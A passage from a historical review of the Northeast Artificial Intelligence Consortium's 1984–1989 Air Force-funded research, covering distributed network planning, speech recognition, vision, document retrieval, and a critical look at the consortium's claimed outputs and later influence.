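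### What the experiments measured

Meyer and Conry reported experiments only on plan generation. They compared Clarkson's method with three others on small simulated networks of twelve sites and five centres. In the first alternative, one program had full details of the network. In the second, each centre worked out its own pieces and sent them to a single centre for assembly. In the third, each centre sent its pieces to every other centre, and they all assembled the routes.

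The single program with full details was the slowest on every network, which is not very surprising because the other three methods divided the work among five agents. When the centres formed a line, those three took about the same time. On a ring, Clarkson's method was slower than the other two for small numbers of broken circuits, but the difference shrank as the number grew. Assembly at a single centre did best overall on both networks.

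Clarkson's method had an advantage in speed only when every centre had a link to every other. With many circuits to restore, the three divided methods ranked as follows:

| Method | Planning time | Processor time per agent | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents extend each other's routes (Clarkson) | Shortest | Middle | Most |
| One centre assembles the routes | Longer | Least | Fewest |
| Every centre assembles the routes | Longer | Most | Middle |

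Meyer and Conry argued that a military network should not depend on one centre, which an enemy could destroy, and this is a good reason to accept some extra messages. But their experiments did not test whether the other agents could carry on after a centre was removed, so they measured the drawbacks of doing without a central planner but not the benefit. According to the final summary of Clarkson's work in Weiss and Brulé's report, the group had yet to determine how robust its methods were under stress, which was probably the most important test for a system meant to work during a war.

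Lesser reported to the Navy in *Coordination in Distributed Problem-Solving Networks* that his group at the University of Massachusetts had finished a working negotiation prototype between April and September 1989, late in the project. In *Multistage negotiation for distributed constraint satisfaction*, Conry, Kuwabara and colleagues (1991) later presented the method as a way to solve a wider class of problems in which separate agents must satisfy shared constraints.

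The work also produced tools that did not depend on the communications problem. SIMULACT simulated many agents on one or more Lisp machines and let researchers attach gauges to see what each agent was doing. Brulé and Weiss report that by the end of 1987 SIMULACT ran on a network of these machines and that Clarkson had demonstrated it at the main American AI conference. A companion program let a communications expert draw the network with familiar symbols instead of typing in thousands of parts.

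Agents at the same centre also needed to share information without always agreeing. Clarkson's multi-agent truth maintenance system gave them a common set of default beliefs and kept a separate overlay of changes for each agent. For example, the defaults might list a link as working while the fault-finding agent's overlay marks it as broken. The restoral agent would not have to accept this at once, but the system could find the disagreement by comparing the two agents' overlays. It saved time by storing and switching only the overlays. Buffalo's work on plans used belief revision differently.

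### Office assistants, forest fires and warnings

The Massachusetts group wanted programs that would help people with long tasks such as developing software or following office procedures. GRAPPLE, the plan-recognition program that Buffalo's partners had tried on stories about tutoring, also looked for a user's mistakes and could make plausible assumptions about missing details. POLYMER instead built part of a plan, carried it out with the user and filled in the rest as the situation became clearer.

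People often have good reasons to depart from official procedure, so the group added a component called SPANDEX to POLYMER. When a user did something unexpected, SPANDEX classified the exception and tried to explain how the action might still fit the plan. Kautz's complete hierarchy had excluded this case. Weiss and Brulé describe these abilities but give no figures for how often the assistants guessed correctly or whether they saved anyone time.

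In August 1988 Clarkson and Massachusetts began a joint project on planning under time constraints, using simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. An agent called the fireboss directed bulldozers and other crews while the fire spread according to wind, terrain and vegetation. Conry, Meyer and colleagues (1990) explain in *Distributed Planning for Dynamic Environments in the Presence of Time Constraints* that five minutes passed in the simulated park for every second the planner used the processor, so a better plan that took longer to compute could arrive too late.

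The designers gave each agent quick reflexes as well as a slower planning component. A bulldozer about to drive into the fire stopped by reflex and notified its planner afterwards. When there was more time to decide, the scheduler made a rough estimate of each action's value and refined it until time ran out. The group also tried several firebosses, each with its own region. A fireboss asked a neighbour for help if a fire was near their border, and the neighbour decided based only on how many bulldozers it had free, without considering whether a fire might soon break out in its own region. Conry and colleagues called the work "not yet mature" and were still collecting data on how well the scheduling worked.

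Colgate's project was the closest to the everyday work of an intelligence analyst. Its planner, POPLAR, was for indications and warning, which means spotting signs that an opponent is preparing to act. POPLAR was supposed to take in reports of events, infer the plans and goals behind them, and suggest a response. Sergei Nirenburg's group did not try to make it understand reports in ordinary English, so the events had to be entered in a prepared form. The group built versions 1.3 and 2.0 and set goals for a much-changed version 3.0, but the project ended when Nirenburg left.

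## What the five years produced and what followed

Most of the consortium's other projects were meant to get information into a computer from speech, photographs or sensors, or to find it in a large collection. The table shows how far each had progressed when the contract ended in December 1989, according to the researchers' own accounts.

| Project | What the group built | What it left unfinished |
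|---|---|---|
| Speech (Rochester Institute of Technology) | Programs that identified sounds and matched them to words | The stage that would work out the meaning |
| Aerial photographs (Rensselaer) | A fast way to match a known pattern of points to an image | Interpretation of a whole photograph |
| Parallel vision (Rochester) | A neural-network simulator and a two-eyed robot head | A link between the robot and a planning program |
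| metaProlog (Syracuse) | Two compilers for a language that could reason about its own rules and proofs | A settled theory of the language's logic |
| Very large knowledge bases (Syracuse) | A demonstration that searched short codes instead of full records | Working versions of its parallel and optical machines |
| Object recognition (Syracuse) | Programs that located partly hidden solid shapes | Motion, texture and stereo vision |
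| Document retrieval (Massachusetts) | Programs that combined several kinds of evidence | A full test of its probability model |
| Surveillance (four members) | The shell of a simulator | Typical objects to put in it, and any reasoning algorithms |
| Household sounds (Massachusetts and Boston) | A program that diagnosed faults in its own signal processing | The part that would correct them |
| Aircraft identification (Syracuse) | A program that told five airliners apart | Any military aircraft |

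Some of these gaps are easy to excuse because the projects were short. The household-sounds project lasted eight months and the retrieval project fourteen. The aircraft program is harder to excuse. It was meant to help commanders tell friendly forces from hostile ones, but the aircraft it distinguished were all airliners: the Boeing 707, 727 and 747, the DC-10 and Concorde. It used experimental data from Ohio State University.

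### Speech

The speech project ran for all five years and had a very ambitious goal, to build a program that would understand continuous speech from any speaker, using a large vocabulary. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Speech Recognition* (Rhody and Biles, 1990) describes a program modelled on experts who can read a spectrogram, a picture of the energy in a sound at each frequency over time. The program first sorted the sound into vowel-like stretches, strong hisses, weak hisses and silence. It then identified the individual speech sounds, or phonemes, and looked for words that matched them.

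The group tested each stage separately:

| Stage | Test material | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hissing consonants, such as *s* | 43 sounds from four speakers | 60% (men 74%, the one woman 37%) |
| Stop consonants, such as *t* | The recordings that had trained the program | 97% |
| Vowels, in slices of five milliseconds | Recordings held back from training | 47% |
| Phrases | 42 phrases with a tenth of the phonemes wrong | 80% at best |

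The 97 per cent overstates how well the program would do on new recordings, where Rhody and Biles expected about 70 per cent. The vowel program also did worse on new recordings, scoring 47 per cent on them and 64 per cent on its training recordings. A second program then combined the slices into whole vowels and did better. The expert system for hissing consonants needed a person to read the spectrogram. It asked the user questions, such as whether there was a concentration of energy at about 5 kHz, and applied its rules to the answers.

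The program found words by comparing the string of phonemes with each entry in a dictionary and adding a penalty for every sound that was missing, extra or different. It kept a word if the average penalty was low enough. This method was biased against short words, because one wrong sound raises the average far more in a word of three sounds than in a word of nine. When the group adjusted for word length, the share of phrases in which the program found every word rose from 66 to 80 per cent.

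The program found every word, but it proposed about ninety words for each correct one. Rhody and Biles calculated that with twenty candidates at each of ten places in a phrase, a later stage would have to choose among 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible phrases. The program also took about three minutes per phrase, and they concluded that another method was needed.

The later stage was supposed to use knowledge of what fighter pilots talk about. The group took a 656-word vocabulary from an Air Force study of simulated missions. Pilots leave out most of the grammar, so "Chaff and flares" could be a request to test these defences, arm them or release them, depending on whether the pilot is checking the aircraft or already fighting. The group planned to store each request as an action with an actor, an object and a recipient, and to fill in missing parts from the situation. Rhody and Biles's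 opening summary describes a prototype that turned sound into a representation of meaning, but later in the same volume they write that the work on meaning was "not yet at the implementation phase."

### Photographs, robots and large databases

Rensselaer's goal also narrowed. In 1987 it was to mimic a trained analyst interpreting objects in a single black-and-white aerial photograph. Modestino and Nagy (1988), in *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report 1986*, had approached this by dividing the picture into regions and identifying them. The final volume deals with the narrower problem of matching a known arrangement of points to points in an image when some are missing from the image and others in it do not belong.

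The number of possible matches grows exponentially with the number of points, so a program cannot try them all. Rensselaer's method looked for the match that gave the most compact description of the data, and got close to the best answer in a reasonable time. It worked on flat, rigid patterns, and the group tried it on aerial photographs from RADC. According to Weiss and Brulé, the underlying idea was older than the project, which contributed a new implementation and new kinds of image.

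Christopher Brown's vision group at the University of Rochester had wider influence. Its Connectionist Simulator, a program for experimenting with neural networks, went to hundreds of sites worldwide. The group also built a robot head with two cameras, on the theory that some problems of vision become easier if the viewer can move. The robot's first task was to keep a balloon in the air, which required analysing images and controlling an arm at the same time. A paper on the work won a best-paper award at the main international AI conference in 1989, though the group still called vision "an intractable but central problem".

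At Syracuse, Kenneth Bowen extended the logic-programming language Prolog. An ordinary Prolog program answers questions from one collection of facts and rules. A program in Bowen's metaProlog could treat a whole collection as an object and pass it to another procedure. It could also examine the proof of an answer, which would help it explain a diagnosis. Both metaProlog compilers ran at about 8,000 to 10,000 logical inferences a second on a VAX, roughly the speed of the group's compiler for ordinary Prolog.

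In *Computer Architecture for Very Large Knowledge Bases*, Berra, Ghafoor and colleagues (1990) dealt with stores of facts and rules too big for a computer's main memory. They gave each fact or rule a short code made from its parts, so the computer could search the small file of codes first and fetch only the records that might match. Unlike ordinary database indexes, this scheme handled rules as well as facts. The group designed a machine that would spread the codes over many disks and search them in parallel, and made an initial design for an optical machine.

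### Weighing evidence about documents

The Massachusetts retrieval project started from the failings of keyword search. A program that returns only the documents that logically satisfy a query will miss useful ones, because people describe both their needs and their documents incompletely. In *Knowledge Base Retrieval Using Plausible Inference*, Croft and Cohen (1990) also noted that different search methods find different relevant documents, even when they do equally well on average. Other researchers had tried to pick the best method for each query but had found nothing in a query that predicted which method would work best.

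Croft and Cohen combined the methods instead. They scored each document on the words it shared with the query, then adjusted the score using its similarity to other documents and, in some tests, its citations. They reported that theirs was the first series of experiments to do consistently better than the best statistical ranking.

The group had turned to a more general probability model by the end of the contract. W. Bruce Croft continued the work under a separate grant from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). *Retrieval Using Plausible Inference*, his 1991 report on that grant, describes a network that links documents to the concepts they contain, and those concepts to the user's query. The program treats one document at a time as observed and calculates the probability that the user's need is met. It then ranks the documents by that probability.

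Suppose, with invented figures, that someone wants papers on engine icing. If that phrase appears in a paper, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper is really about the subject. If a librarian has indexed it under engine icing, the chance is 70 per cent. One simple way to combine the two is to multiply the chances that each is misleading:

1 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.88

A paper with both kinds of evidence therefore ranks first, one with only the index term second, and one with only the phrase third. A search that required the phrase would miss the second paper. Croft reported that average precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, improved by up to 60 per cent on collections of up to about 3,000 documents.

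### Papers, degrees and awards

Weiss and Brulé count close to 500 published papers and over 70 technical reports. The members also released the Connectionist Simulator, the interval program TIMELOGIC, and the representation systems HORNE and RHET. Buffalo ported its semantic-network software, SNePS, to more than seven kinds of computer.

Five of the universities gave figures for people:

| University | Master's degrees | Doctorates | New AI staff |
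|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | Not given | 11 | 5 faculty |
| Clarkson | 3 | 2 | 3 faculty |
| Massachusetts | 34 | 3 | Research faculty up "by a factor of 141%" |
| Rochester | 5 | 4 | At least 1 faculty |
| Rochester Institute of Technology | 13 | No doctoral programme | 4 faculty, 2 researchers |

The totals are 55 master's degrees and 20 doctorates, with at least 26 more doctorates in progress. The Massachusetts figure for faculty could mean growth to either 1.4 or 2.4 times the original number. Massachusetts also added nineteen AI courses, Clarkson six and the Rochester Institute of Technology four, not counting eight on special topics.

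Henry Kautz won the most important award, the 1989 Computers and Thought prize, which an international committee gives every two years. His doctoral thesis on plan recognition was consortium work. His supervisor, James Allen, received a Presidential Young Investigator award from the National Science Foundation. Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* won a publishers' prize as the best new book in technology and engineering for 1987.

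The consortium's partial list of industrial contacts has 27 names, from IBM, Lockheed and Xerox to a bank and a power company. The relationships included joint conferences, consulting and shared research, but the list does not show which company did what. Texas Instruments donated computers, and Rockwell held a joint symposium with the consortium in June 1988.

### How much was the consortium's doing

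These totals are a poor measure of what RADC's money bought, because they probably include much of what the members published with other support. Five hundred papers is about 26 for each of the nineteen projects. Allen's project, one of the most successful, produced a little over two dozen in five years, and the retrieval project listed seven. Several other projects ran for less than two years. The list of books and chapters even has items dated 1984, which must have been written before or just after work began that September.

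Some papers are clearly connected to the consortium. Shin and Berra, for instance, credit its contract in their survey of machines for large knowledge bases. Others were claimed by more than one project. Croft's report to AFOSR cites at least three 1989 papers as progress under the new grant, although the consortium's retrieval volume had already listed them.

The degree counts have the same problem. Buffalo's eleven doctorates appear to be all the AI doctorates the university awarded, while the consortium supported seventeen Buffalo graduate students in some way. The Rochester Institute of Technology's speech project led to four completed master's degrees, not thirteen. AI theses across the institute rose from 5 to 60, so the consortium's managers could have claimed more than they did.

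Other sponsors also paid for some of the tools. RADC and Texas Instruments funded the institute's speech workstation separately, and seven companies gave the retrieval group some support. Rochester's vision researchers wrote that the consortium's contribution had been "multiplied by other resources". That could be a good return on a small grant, but the mixed funding makes it impossible to say what the grant achieved alone.

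In their 1987 report, Brulé and Weiss acknowledged that recruiting students and faculty and improving facilities were "driven largely by individual institutions." Three years later, the same two managers presented the growth in students and faculty as "substantial evidence of success." They had no comparison with similar universities outside the consortium, and AI departments were growing in many places in the mid-1980s.

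The evidence that the consortium made a difference is strongest at its smaller members. In 1984, the Rochester Institute of Technology had one AI specialist, one survey course and no funded AI research. By 1989 it had nine specialists, counting staff of its research company, and nine funded projects, most of them for the government. At least two of the others grew directly out of the institute's work with RADC. The University of Massachusetts and the University of Rochester already had established AI groups and would probably have expanded anyway.

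### Use by the Air Force

The consortium's reports do not name any system that the Air Force put into service. The consortium wanted to show results and would surely have mentioned one if it existed. The final report dates from December 1990, so it could not cover later adoption, but there is no evidence of that either.

The consortium's work came closest to adoption when it helped other people's projects. Clarkson's researchers worked with contractors who were building prototype systems for managing communications networks, and Weiss and Brulé write that this helped to pass the technology on. Rhody and Biles list a transfer of speech technology to RADC but do not say what RADC did with it. RADC employees also attended the consortium's meetings at Griffiss Air Force Base in 1987 and 1988. One of the original aims was to build up the laboratory's own knowledge of AI, and a list of deployed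 systems would not show whether the consortium achieved this.

### The downturn after 1987

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose workstations became fast enough to run Lisp. Many companies also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office that year and cut spending on AI, which he thought had been oversold.

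No source connects this downturn to the end of the NAIC in 1989. The five-year contract ran its full term, and the consortium was still expanding during the downturn. The forest-fire project began in August 1988 and the household-sounds project in February 1989, and attendance at the consortium's meetings nearly tripled in 1988. Almost every group ended its final report with plans for more research, so the members clearly hoped for further money. Why RADC did not extend the arrangement is unknown.

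The collapse of the Lisp machine affected the consortium's software. The consortium had standardised on the Explorer, and Texas Instruments dropped it within a few years. Programs in portable Common Lisp, such as SNePS and TIMELOGIC, could move to other computers. The speech group's workstation would have been much harder to move because its menus and graphical programming were built for the Explorer.

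### Later work

Croft's network model became the basis of INQUERY, a retrieval system his group developed in the early 1990s. INQUERY was the most widely used descendant of the consortium's research. The Library of Congress chose it for THOMAS, the website where the public could search bills before Congress from 1995. The early experiments were part of the NAIC's work, but the AFOSR grant supported much of the model's later development.

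By the end of the contract, Shapiro's group at Buffalo had concluded that reasoning and acting should not be separate components, because drawing a conclusion can be treated as an action. Deepak Kumar, one of the group's doctoral students, developed this idea in the early 1990s into a single system that let a program use one set of rules to decide both what to believe and what to do. Buffalo continued to release new versions of SNePS into the 2000s.

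RADC, by then renamed Rome Laboratory, joined DARPA in a planning initiative at the start of the 1990s. The initiative's best-known product was DART, a tool for scheduling military transport that planners used during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War. BBN and other contractors built DART, so it was not a consortium system. But the initiative also paid for university research, and Paul Cohen at Massachusetts and Allen at Rochester both took part.

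Allen's TRAINS project followed naturally from his work for the NAIC. A person and a computer planned rail freight shipments together in ordinary English, which required the computer to have both temporal reasoning and plan recognition. Unlike Buffalo's block-stacking program, which carried out plans that a person typed in, TRAINS could suggest parts of the plan and point out problems with the person's ideas.
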